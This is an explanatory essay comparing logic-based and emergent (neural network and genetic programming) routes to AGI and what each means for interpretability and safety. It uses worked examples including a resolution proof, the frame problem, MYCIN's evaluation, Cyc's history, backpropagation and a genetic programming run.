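# Emergent and logic-based methods of building artificial general intelligence, and what each means for safety

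## The two kinds of method and the distinctions between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have tried to build one in two broad ways. Some write down what the machine should know and rules for reasoning from it. Others use training or evolution to produce a mechanism, and keep it if it performs well, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. The leading systems of 2026 come mostly from training, which gives some urgency to the old question of whether building a machine without understanding it makes harm more likely.

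To see what each kind of builder knows, suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. One programmer interviews the loan officers and writes down their rules: refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year; refuse anyone whose debts take more than 40% of income, unless a guarantor signs. The program checks each application against these rules. The programmer knows what every rule means and who asked for it, and if an applicant complains, she can point to the rule he failed. But she doesn't know how well the rules predict repayment. The officers may be wrong about the 40% limit, and nothing in the program would reveal the mistake.

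A second programmer starts with the records of 50,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a neural network whose connections have random strengths. The training procedure compares the network's predictions with what happened and adjusts the strengths to reduce the error. She then tests the network on 5,000 loans that she held back, and it predicts 91% of them correctly, which gives her a measurement that her colleague lacks. But her network consists of several thousand numbers, and she can't say what any one of them stands for. If it relies on an accidental pattern in the records, such as the branch where people applied, she will find out only if she checks for it.

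Both gaps are avoidable. The first programmer could also test her rules on the old loans, and the second could train a model with ten numbers instead of thousands and inspect them. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mistaking programmers' habits for part of the method.

### The terms, and a short history

The term AGI is much newer than the ambition to build it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Ben Goertzel (2023), who has designed AGI systems since the 1990s, recounts that he chose it as the title of a 2005 collection of papers, and that the physicist Mark Gubrud later turned out to have used it in 1997. Goertzel concedes that the term still has no agreed definition, but points out that biologists manage well enough without one for "life". Wang and Goertzel describe intelligence in this sense as a general-purpose capability that can extend to fundamentally new areas. Bennett (2025),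 in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, requires a machine to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. The definitions set different thresholds, but all require breadth.

Logic-based AI systems, also called symbolic AI, store knowledge as readable statements and use stated rules of inference to draw conclusions from them. The first loan program is a very small example. Larger programs that collect a specialist's knowledge in this form are called expert systems.

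Connectionism is the attempt to build intelligence from networks of simple numerical units. The system learns the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, from examples. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that one part of the usual unit adds up evidence and another makes a decision based on a threshold.

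Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, scores each on a test, and breeds the next generation by altering the best scorers and swapping pieces between them. Run on the loan records, it might produce a formula such as "refuse if debt divided by income exceeds 0.37 and the applicant has held the job for under two years". In an emergent method, people specify a search or training process, and that process produces the working mechanism without anyone writing it. Genetic programming and neural network training are both emergent methods.

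Artificial intelligence got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early trainable network, in 1958, but symbolic programs advanced so fast in the 1960s that networks were, in Minsky's words, "swiftly outclassed". Expert systems spread through business in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way of training networks with several layers, and in 1992 John Koza published the book that established genetic programming. A chess program built on search beat the world champion in 1997. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion learned numbers, followed in 2020. By 2026 arguments about how near AGI is mostly concern language models, many of which use calculators, program interpreters and other symbolic tools.

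### Four distinctions inside one contrast

People telling this history tend to combine several distinctions into a single contest, with logic, theory and patience on one side and networks, tinkering and quick results on the other. A mailing-list exchange from September 1998 shows how this happens. A correspondent had urged copying the brain's neural networks, and Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that both schools were "flat wrong". He defined classical AI as the idea that computers work by manipulating meaningful symbols, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so it has to be captured in a neural net. Yudkowsky returned to the quarrel in blog posts of 2007 and 2008.

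These definitions are compatible because one concerns what the machine's knowledge consists of and the other concerns how the knowledge got there. Yudkowsky could therefore hold that people must program thought by hand, with a great deal of work, out of elements smaller than the concepts of classical AI. This position was coherent, though it doesn't fit the usual contrast between the two kinds of method, and it was untested because he had a design but no working program.

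The first distinction is whether a method uses readable symbols or numbers. Symbols can be as opaque as numerical weights if there are enough of them and nobody has kept the idea that organised them. Minsky gives an example. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows at least two of four warning signs, A, B, C and D. In elementary logic, the rule becomes "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Each piece is readable, but the simple idea behind the rule is hard to see. A rule of "at least ten of twenty signs" would need 184,756 such pieces.

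Whether people wrote a mechanism is separate from whether it consists of readable symbols or numbers. The formula that genetic programming found for the bank consists of readable symbols, but nobody wrote it. A bank can also have a committee write a scorecard that gives 30 points for owning a house and 15 for a steady job, then adds them up. The scorecard consists of numbers, much like a tiny network, but people wrote all of it.

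Builders also differ in why they expect a system to work. In principled development, they start from a theory that lets them explain in advance why the system should work and predict what it will do. Other builders try things and keep a heuristic, a rule or technique that usually works, without a proof that it does. Neither loan programmer has a theory of repayment. One relies on the officers' experience and the other on her 5,000 held-back loans. A method can be described mathematically and still lack such a theory. Minsky observed that a network has a simple description, as a map from one list of numbers to another, while theorists had little idea how hard it was to find good weights for one.

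The last distinction is speed of progress, where symbolic methods once led and networks lead as of 2026. In the 1960s symbolic programs gave quick results, while networks needed more computing power than anyone had. As late as 1990, Minsky wrote that symbolic systems "are shrewd from the start" and that networks learned a bit but showed few signs of becoming smart. Since the logic hasn't changed, the reversal must be due largely to hardware and data. A safety argument based on logic being inherently slow therefore depends on the circumstances of one period.

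### Neats, scruffies and Minsky's essay

In the mid-1970s Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to understand ordinary language, named the split between theory and trial and error by dividing his colleagues into neats and scruffies. Neats, such as John McCarthy at Stanford, built on a single formal scheme, usually logic, and wanted mathematical grounds for believing that their programs were correct. Scruffies, including Schank, combined whatever seemed to help and tested as they went. Minsky's laboratory at MIT had a reputation for the scruffy style, where people would spend long hours adjusting a program until it worked.

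Symbolic methods can be neat or scruffy. Schank's programs were scruffy and stored common-sense knowledge in large, untidy webs of symbols. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to put common sense into machine-readable form, holds millions of facts and is also both symbolic and scruffy. Neural networks have been classed as neat and, more recently, as scruffy. In the 2003 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig declared a victory for the neats because the methods of the 1990s, including neural networks, rested on statistics and the mathematics of optimisation. They had changed their minds by the 2021 edition because deep learning takes so much tuning and retesting in practice.

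Minsky's essay appeared in an MIT volume in 1990 and in *AI Magazine* in 1991. Its title joins the oppositions with "or", as though they were one, but Minsky argues against picking a side in any of them. Top-down work, he wrote, begins with a task as common-sense psychology describes it and breaks the task into parts until a programmer can build them. It handles planning and long searches well. It fails in everyday situations because a logical rule applies only when its conditions are met exactly, and outside mathematics almost every statement of the form "for all X, P(X)" has exceptions. Bottom-up work begins with simple units and connects them. It recognises patterns well, but in 1990 it was poor at anything that required holding one partial result in memory while working on another.

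He called opacity the networks' most serious limitation. Other parts of a larger system cannot inspect the knowledge in a network's weights or reason about it, and it is hard to tell which piece deserves credit for a success. He therefore predicted that large uniform networks would eventually stop improving, though he allowed that the limit might lie beyond any size people needed. He proposed a machine of many specialised parts, some symbolic and some connectionist, that would supervise one another.

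Minsky thought that nobody should expect neural networks in general to parse the nested phrases of ordinary language, but language models now do so routinely. In his partial defence, he was criticising networks with little built-in structure, and modern language models have more of it than the networks he was looking at. His remark about opacity has held up better. Bennett, writing 35 years later, still lists poor interpretability among the drawbacks of trained models.

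### Symbolic, emergent and hybrid designs

Surveys of AGI designs usually sort them into three groups. In *A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007) called the groups cognitivist (their word for symbolic), emergent and hybrid. Cognitive architectures are blueprints for a whole mind, with memory, perception and reasoning. Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier (2008) sorted them by a similar scheme in *Cognitive Architectures*, a survey presented at the AGI conference in Memphis. They also described the kinds of memory and learning typical of each group, and predicted that hybrids would become more common.

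Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, checked that prediction against 86 architectures, 55 of them still in development, and found that hybrids were the largest group. One of them, CLARION, keeps explicit facts as symbols and practical skills in a form below the level of symbols. According to the review, a symbolic architecture needs a lot of work on its initial knowledge but then runs immediately. An emergent one is easier to design but does nothing useful until someone trains it, and later training may damage what it learned before.

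However, the count omits deep learning, which would dominate the next decade. Kotseruba and colleagues excluded it because they considered it a way to solve practical problems rather than a unified framework. Hybrids were therefore the most common only among designs whose creators called them architectures. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) still divides systems into the same three groups and rates hybrids as strong candidates for AGI.

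The scheme also covers only one of the four questions, the one about symbols and numbers. "Emergent" in these surveys mostly means networks, but genetic programming is an emergent method that can produce a readable program. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, warn that different researchers will draw the line between "symbolic" and "subsymbolic" differently. Bennett instead sorts methods by technique. Search, in his sense, constructs an answer step by step inside a given structure, as a route planner does with a map. Approximation adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs roughly match the data. Search gives answers that people can verify, but it becomes very slow when the possibilities multiply. Approximation can handle noise and scale but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

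### Four hard cases

Some real and imagined systems fit neither side of the popular contrast.

| System | Knowledge held as | Produced by | Reason to expect it to work | Speed of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system of rules of thumb | Readable rules | People | Trial | Fast at first, then slow |
| OpenCog | Symbols and numbers | People and learning | Partly theory | Slow |
| AIXI | An equation over all possible programs | People wrote the equation; it weighs the programs | Theory | None in exact form |
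| Language model with a proof checker | Numbers in the model, symbols in the proof | Training; people wrote the checker | Trial for the model, proof for each accepted answer | Fast, given enough computing power |

An expert system is hand-written and readable, but it relies on trial and error as much as any neural network does. In Minsky's account of how people built these systems, the programmer adds a rule whenever no existing rule fits a case or the system does something wrong. This works well on small problems, but as the list grows, each new rule is more likely to interact with the old ones in unexpected ways. A programmer who understands every line may still be unable to predict how the whole system will behave.

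OpenCog is Goertzel's long-running attempt at a hybrid. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), it grew out of Webmind (1997–2001) and the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001–2008), and gave way in 2021 to a new version called Hyperon. A quarter of a century of work on these systems has not yet produced AGI. Hyperon combines probabilistic logic, neural networks and a shared store of knowledge. The design rests on a theoretical claim that Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises this as the claim that the computation takes unreasonably long unless the parts help each other. That is a reason to expect the design to work, but a much less rigorous one than a proof, and Bennett warns that hybrids without firm theory risk being ad hoc.

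AIXI is the purest case of theory. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a definition of an ideal agent, which at step $k$ chooses its action by this rule:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step that the agent plans for. The agent learns through the innermost sum, which runs over every program $q$ that, on a universal computer $U$ and given the agent's actions, would output exactly those observations and rewards. Each program is a guess about how the world works, and its weight halves with each extra bit of its length $\ell(q)$. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The agent plans through the alternating sums and maxima, averaging over what the world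 might do and assuming that it will choose its own best action at every later step.

No computer can carry this out exactly, since no general procedure can determine what every possible program will output. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* calls the theory sound but the approximations too slow for practical use. Bennett is more critical of the theory, because which programs count as short depends on the choice of $U$. For any agent, some choice of $U$ makes that agent optimal on the measure of intelligence that goes with AIXI.

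AIXI poses a problem for safety because its knowledge would be in programs that nobody had written or read. A mathematician can understand the whole equation, but an agent that followed it would represent the world with whichever programs happened to fit its experience. A builder can learn from this kind of theory that the agent will maximize expected reward, by its own weighting of the possibilities, but not what it will come to believe about the world or what it will do to get the reward.

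Attaching a language model to a logic program reverses the arrangement. The model, an opaque product of training, proposes a proof in a formal language, and a human-written checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by a stated rule. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, similarly combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. Researchers disagree about what to call such combinations. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) classifies GPT-4 with the Wolfram Alpha calculation engine as a hybrid, while Goertzel calls the same pairing a language model as long as the model coordinates the other parts. Whatever the label, a user can trust an accepted proof without understanding the network that wrote it, but the guarantee covers only that proof and not the network's other behavior.

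## How logic-based systems work and where they stalled

Early AI researchers hoped that a machine would find proofs as well as check them, starting from plain facts about everyday life. John McCarthy presented the idea in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he gave at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958 and published the next year. McCarthy and Minsky explained in a progress report from MIT that his proposed program, the advice taker, would accept both declarative sentences and commands. A declarative sentence such as "the car is at home" only has to be true, so a person could improve the machine by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside.

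McCarthy's example was planning a trip to the airport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) points out that a solution might look like a proof that certain actions will get the traveller there. McCarthy kept to this approach for decades, and his draft *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) still concerns programs that store information in logical languages and use inference to choose actions.

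### A derivation in full

A logic-based system has a knowledge base, which is the collection of statements it treats as true. An inference rule is a pattern for producing new statements from old ones, and a query is a statement the user wants the system to prove. A simplified version of the airport problem needs four statements: Ann is at home, the car is at home, anyone in the same place as the car can drive, and anyone who can drive can reach the airport. The query is "Ann can reach the airport."

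Resolution, a method that Alan Robinson published in 1965, needs only one inference rule. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", it produces "Q or R". This is valid because either P is false and Q must hold, or P is true and R must hold. Before starting, the system rewrites each "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". It adds the denial of the query and looks for a contradiction. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and the letters x, y and p stand for any person or place.

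| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At(Ann, Home) | Knowledge base |
| 2 | At(Car, Home) | Knowledge base |
| 3 | ¬At(x, p) ∨ ¬At(Car, p) ∨ CanDrive(x) | Knowledge base |
| 4 | ¬CanDrive(y) ∨ CanReach(y, Airport) | Knowledge base |
| 5 | ¬CanReach(Ann, Airport) | Denial of the query |
| 6 | ¬CanDrive(Ann) | Lines 4 and 5, with y = Ann |
| 7 | ¬At(Ann, p) ∨ ¬At(Car, p) | Lines 3 and 6, with x = Ann |
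| 8 | ¬At(Car, Home) | Lines 1 and 7, with p = Home |
| 9 | Contradiction | Lines 2 and 8 |

Denying that Ann can reach the airport contradicts the knowledge base, so if the knowledge base is true, she can.

A proof method is sound if it derives only statements that must be true whenever the whole knowledge base is true. It is complete if it can derive every such statement. Logicians write $KB \vdash \varphi$ when a method can derive the statement $\varphi$ from the knowledge base, and $KB \models \varphi$ when $\varphi$ is true in every situation in which the knowledge base is true. The two properties are then converses:

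$$\text{Soundness: if } KB \vdash \varphi \text{ then } KB \models \varphi \qquad\qquad \text{Completeness: if } KB \models \varphi \text{ then } KB \vdash \varphi$$

Resolution is sound, and it is complete in the sense that if the denial of a query contradicts the knowledge base, some finite series of steps will expose the contradiction. If the query doesn't follow from the knowledge base, the search may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can always detect that a query doesn't follow.

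Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, gives the example of concluding that Fido is an animal because all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog. The conclusion is certain if Fido really is a dog "and not a cleverly disguised automaton". In Ann's case, if her sister has taken the car, line 2 is false, and Ann may be stuck at home even though every step of the proof is valid. Line 3 is false as a general rule anyway, since many people who stand next to cars can't drive.

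### Too many possible steps

The airport proof took four steps, with hardly any choice at each. In a large knowledge base, many statements can be combined at each step. If there are 10 options at every step, a 5-step proof is one of 100,000 possible sequences, and a 10-step proof is one of 10 billion. A computer that tries a million sequences per second would get through all the 10-step sequences in under three hours, but it would need about 32 years for 15 steps and 3 million years for 20. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

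Most of these sequences lead to true but pointless conclusions. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, argued that a system can't determine from its axioms alone which inferences are worth making, because that depends on its goals. Two agents with identical beliefs could therefore be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, similarly argued that deduction can test whether a step is allowed but can't generate good candidates or compare them.

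In the 1970s, many researchers hoped to find a general search method powerful enough to solve hard problems. According to Bobrow and Stefik, no one found one. Expert systems then began to solve hard problems with ordinary search, and researchers concluded that the power came from knowledge about the subject. A doctor, for example, knows enough to check only the likely causes of a cough instead of every disease in the textbook. But people had to supply these systems with much more knowledge.

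### The frame problem

Planning also requires statements about change. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the situation calculus, a notation in which Holds(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, and Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone performs action a in s. A programmer can easily write that Ann is at the airport after she drives there. But it doesn't follow that her house is still white, because nothing in the knowledge base rules out that driving to the airport changes the house's color. McCarthy and Hayes used the name "frame problem" for the problem of representing everything that an action leaves unchanged.

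Suppose a system has 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can change, which makes 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes three facts, the other 99,700 pairs each need a statement such as "driving does not change the colour of the house". Each new action needs almost 1,000 more. This method works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have applied it successfully to quite complex problems, but the number of statements makes it difficult to use.

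The obvious economy is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless some statement implies otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove an old conclusion. Here the conclusion "the house is still white" has to give way if someone adds that Ann's trip included hiring a painter. In 1980 three papers proposed nonmonotonic logics, which allow this. One was by McCarthy, one by Raymond Reiter, and one by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. In Reiter's version a single pattern replaces the 99,700 statements:

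$$\text{by default,}\quad Holds(f, s) \leftrightarrow Holds(f, Result(a, s))$$

A few years later Steve Hanks and McDermott found a case where the pattern fails, now called the Yale shooting problem. A turkey named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. People conclude that Fred dies, which breaks the default once, because Fred stops being alive. But the logic permits another story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. That also breaks the default once, so the logic doesn't favor the first story. A planning program built on this rule couldn't confirm that loading the gun, waiting, and shooting would kill Fred.

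Later formalisms dealt with this by distinguishing caused changes from uncaused ones. Nothing causes the gun to unload, so a logic that minimises uncaused changes rules out the second story. In 1991 Reiter showed how to avoid defaults in many cases. He wrote one axiom for each changeable fact, stating that the fact is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false. For the system above, this means 1,000 axioms instead of nearly 100,000. They are right only if whoever writes them has listed every way each fact can change.

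That condition is hard to meet. McCarthy pointed out that even "turning the key starts the car" has an open-ended list of exceptions. Actions also have indirect effects. When a person walks into a room, for example, their shirt enters too. Philosophers have drawn a wider question from these difficulties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) presents as how people decide on the basis of what is relevant without having to consider everything that isn't. The encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI objects that this wider reading loses touch with the actual logical problem. Researchers have made real progress on the narrow problem, but the wider one is close to the problem of search, which better axioms about change don't solve.

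### MYCIN

The third obstacle was that people had to enter the knowledge by hand. This mattered less for small subjects, and MYCIN shows how well the approach could work on one. A Stanford team built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A typical rule says that if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from what to prescribe, searching for relevant rules and prompting the physician for the facts they needed. The strengths were specialists' judgements, so MYCIN's conclusions lacked the guarantee that resolution provides.

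Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. This time, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received.

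Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists (range 42.5% to 62.5%) and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered the organism responsible in every treatable case, which only three of the five specialists managed.

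Some of the researchers had built MYCIN, so it mattered that the raters didn't know which prescriptions were its own. Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged, and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only 52 favourable ratings to 50. A majority of the raters approved its treatment in seven cases. They approved the treatment the patients had received in the same number, though the hospital physicians tended to give several drugs where one would have done. The evidence supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at this task when given a good written summary, but it doesn't show how the program would have affected patients in a working hospital. Yu and colleagues left that question open, along with cost and legal responsibility, and hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

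Bobrow and Stefik reported that experts often don't realise what they know until they watch a program do something stupid, so building such a system took the repeated correction that Minsky described. A team could do this for a single subject such as meningitis, but with Cyc, Lenat set out to do it for common sense in general.

### Cyc

Lenat's earlier programs, including EURISKO, used rules of thumb to search for discoveries. They worked well at first but then stopped producing new results, and Lenat concluded that they lacked background knowledge. From 1984, staff entered this knowledge into Cyc by hand. Lenat expected that the system would eventually have enough to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

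About a decade later, Lenat's progress report *CYC* put the effort so far at 100 person-years. The project had produced roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms, from which the system had inferred millions of further statements. Yuxi Liu (2025), in a history based on archival research, gives final totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work.

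On these figures, each person-year yielded about 10,000 axioms in the first decade and 15,000 assertions over the whole life of the project. If axioms and assertions are roughly comparable, output per person-year rose by only half. Lenat had expected a much bigger increase, because Cyc was supposed to start acquiring most of its knowledge itself. According to Liu, Lenat repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, but it never came.

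Liu concludes that Cyc failed. That seems right for the goal of general intelligence, although Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, reached long-term financial stability. It is harder to say what the failure proves, because Cyc was a single project with a single design, and someone could always claim that the takeoff needed 300 million assertions. But if a theory doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, builders have little help in deciding when to stop. There is still demand for a knowledge base of this kind. In *A community‐driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and Bennett (2025) write with 29 co-authors that AI still lacks a general, verifiable and widely available source of knowledge.

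### McDermott's critique and the replies

Three years into Cyc, McDermott, a prominent member of the logical school, gave up on the school's central assumption. He had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, and Reichgelt (1987), in a review of the debate, lists him among the logicists he was attacking. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) criticises a programme that Hayes had launched in 1978. Hayes wanted researchers to make an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge in logic before worrying about the programs that would use it.

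McDermott accepted that intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge, but denied that they would get most of their conclusions from it by deduction. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause, and the guess doesn't follow from the premises. People also don't usually prove that a plan will work before trying it. McDermott considered six defences of the logical programme and found them all inadequate.

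One defence was to add a second body of logical statements, a metatheory, to direct the use of the first. McDermott replied that there is nothing useful to say about metatheories in general. Once researchers write a complicated one for each problem, he thought, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Another defence was to use nonmonotonic logic. McDermott objected that it was uncomputable in general, and the example of Fred the turkey had shown that it could give the wrong answer even on a tiny problem.

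McCarthy answered McDermott's paper before it came out, in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that metatheories were no defence, since the underlying statements still had to be right. He admitted that nobody had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, and that even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems. But he thought logic was still "the only game in town". His own group had found two solutions to the problem of Fred's death within months, and he expected anyone who invented a rival language for common sense to end up reintroducing most of logic.

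Doyle largely agreed with McDermott's observations, but thought he had given up too much. He argued that reasoning is something an agent does, and that researchers can still describe it formally before they program it, as long as they describe the agent's preferences and plans along with its beliefs. Bobrow and Stefik thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. They rejected writing knowledge down first, because people discover what is missing only by running the program. They thought logic should be used to show people the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion after some other process had found it.

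In a draft reply, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) raised a difficulty that McDermott had missed. Knowledge from many sources contains contradictions. One careful model of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant may imply that the plant is safe on a given day while another implies that it isn't, and deduction offers no way to choose between them. Worse, in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Hewitt proposed keeping many small theories, each consistent by itself, and settling conflicts between them by debate and negotiation. Cyc's builders also divided its knowledge into separate contexts, partly for this reason.

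McCarthy was right that logicians could repair the turkey problem. But the repair doesn't answer McDermott's main point, which Doyle conceded, that deduction accounts for only a small part of reasoning. McCarthy also said his side would lose if someone found a much better method that wasn't logic in disguise. Language models come close to meeting that condition. They handle a far wider range of ordinary questions about keys, wallets and trips to the airport than any set of axioms has, and nobody wrote axioms into them.

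### What the builders got in return

Despite his criticisms, Hewitt valued the fact that anyone can check a proof from its text alone, at another time and place, which is what makes proof checkers possible. If Ann turns out to be stranded, the system's programmer can read the proof to see how the system reached its conclusion. The proof used four statements from the knowledge base, and at least one of them must be false. The programmer can check whether the car is at home and whether Ann has a licence.

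MYCIN could similarly justify a recommendation to a physician who questioned it by showing the rules it had used. In three of the ten meningitis cases, MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the raters because it prescribed penicillin alone, while many of them preferred a different drug or a combination. A specialist who shared their view could have found the rules responsible and challenged them one at a time. Such a trace shows the rules that actually produced the advice, though they may be as mistaken as the loan officers' 40% limit.

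Repairs could be equally local. In a system of MYCIN's size, an expert who spotted a wrong answer could usually find the statement behind it and change only that one. By the time of the evaluation, someone had also updated MYCIN with a fungal treatment, a low dose of amphotericin B combined with flucytosine, from journal articles too recent for any textbook. Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 made such corrections easier by recording which beliefs supported which others, so that when a user withdrew a statement, the program could find and reconsider the conclusions that rested on it. Nonmonotonic rules helped too, because they let a programmer add an exception without changing the general rule. Whether such repairs stay manageable with millions of statements is a separate question.

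## How neural networks and genetic programming produce working systems

MYCIN's builders could correct it by changing one rule. People who train a neural network correct it with a procedure, usually gradient descent, that adjusts all of its weights slightly at once. No person chooses the value of any weight.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Take a network with a single connection, which multiplies its input by a weight $w$ to produce its output. The weight starts at 0.5. A training example has an input of 2 and a target of 3, so the network outputs 1 when it should output 3. If the objective is squared error, the error is 4. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases:

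$$L=(wx-t)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=2x(wx-t)=2\cdot 2\cdot(1-3)=-8$$

A negative gradient means that a larger weight would reduce the error. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1:

$$w_{\text{new}}=0.5-0.1\times(-8)=1.3$$

The network now outputs 2.6, and the error has fallen from 4 to 0.16. A second step moves the weight to 1.46 and cuts the error to about 0.006. The weight is approaching 1.5, which gives exactly the right answer.

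Useful networks have many layers, and a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the later layers. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised in 1986, finds the gradients by working backwards from the error. Suppose the network has two connections in a row. The first multiplies the input 2 by 0.5 to get 1, and the second multiplies that by 2 to get 2. The target is still 3, so the error is 1.

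As the output rises, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The output changes by 1 for each unit of the second weight, so that weight's gradient is −2 × 1 = −2. The output changes by 2 for each unit of the middle value, so the gradient there is −2 × 2 = −4. The middle value changes by 2 for each unit of the first weight, so that weight's gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. Each stage reuses the number from the stage after it. Real networks also apply a simple function between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero, because otherwise the layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The backward calculation multiplies by the slope of that function in the same way.

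This reuse makes it feasible to train networks with billions of weights. Without it, a programmer could find each gradient by changing one weight slightly and running the network again, but GPT-3 would need 175 billion runs for each training step. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards.

Each gradient is calculated as if the other weights stayed fixed, so the steps have to be small. In the two-weight network, the learning rate of 0.1 that worked well before would give weights of 1.3 and 2.2, an output of 5.72 and an error of 7.4, which is higher than at the start. A rate of 0.01 reduces the error to 0.43. In large networks, people find workable rates mostly by trial.

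Developers train a language model by the same procedure, using text as the examples. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next word fragment), and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of 20% gives an error of 1.61, and 50% gives 0.69. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then usually continue training with other objectives, such as how highly people rate the model's answers.

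People design a neural network's architecture, which specifies how many units there are and how they connect, and choose the data, the objective and settings such as the learning rate. They don't write the weights, which training adjusts to reduce error. If a language model has an internal procedure for adding two numbers, it is there because weights that carried it out reduced the error on text containing sums. Its developers may not know the procedure exists.

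### Genetic programming, step by step

Gradient descent works only if the error changes smoothly as the weights change. Programs usually can't be adjusted this way, because a plus sign can't be changed gradually into a minus sign. Genetic programming avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each candidate program.

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial on the website of Koza's company, shows the method on a problem small enough to follow by hand. The goal is a program whose output equals x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The user chooses the ingredients, which here are x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four arithmetic operations. Division by zero returns 1 so that no program can crash. The user also chooses the fitness measure, the population size, how often each kind of variation happens, and when to stop. Fitness here is the area between the program's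 curve and the target curve, and the run stops when this area is below 0.01 for some program.

The computer then builds four random programs. Each is a tree, with an operation at the top and its inputs on the branches below. For instance, the program (x + 1) − 0 has a minus sign at the top, x + 1 on one branch and 0 on the other.

| Generation | Program | Simplified | Error | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
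| 0 | (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 0.67 | Random |
| 0 | (x · x) + 1 | x² + 1 | 1.00 | Random |
| 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 | about 1.7 | Random |
| 0 | a tree equivalent to x | x | 2.67 | Random |
| 1 | (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 0.67 | Copy |
| 1 | (x ÷ x) + 0 | 1 | 1.00 | Mutation |
| 1 | x − 0 | x | 2.67 | Crossover |
| 1 | ((x + 1) · x) + 1 | x² + x + 1 | 0 | Crossover |

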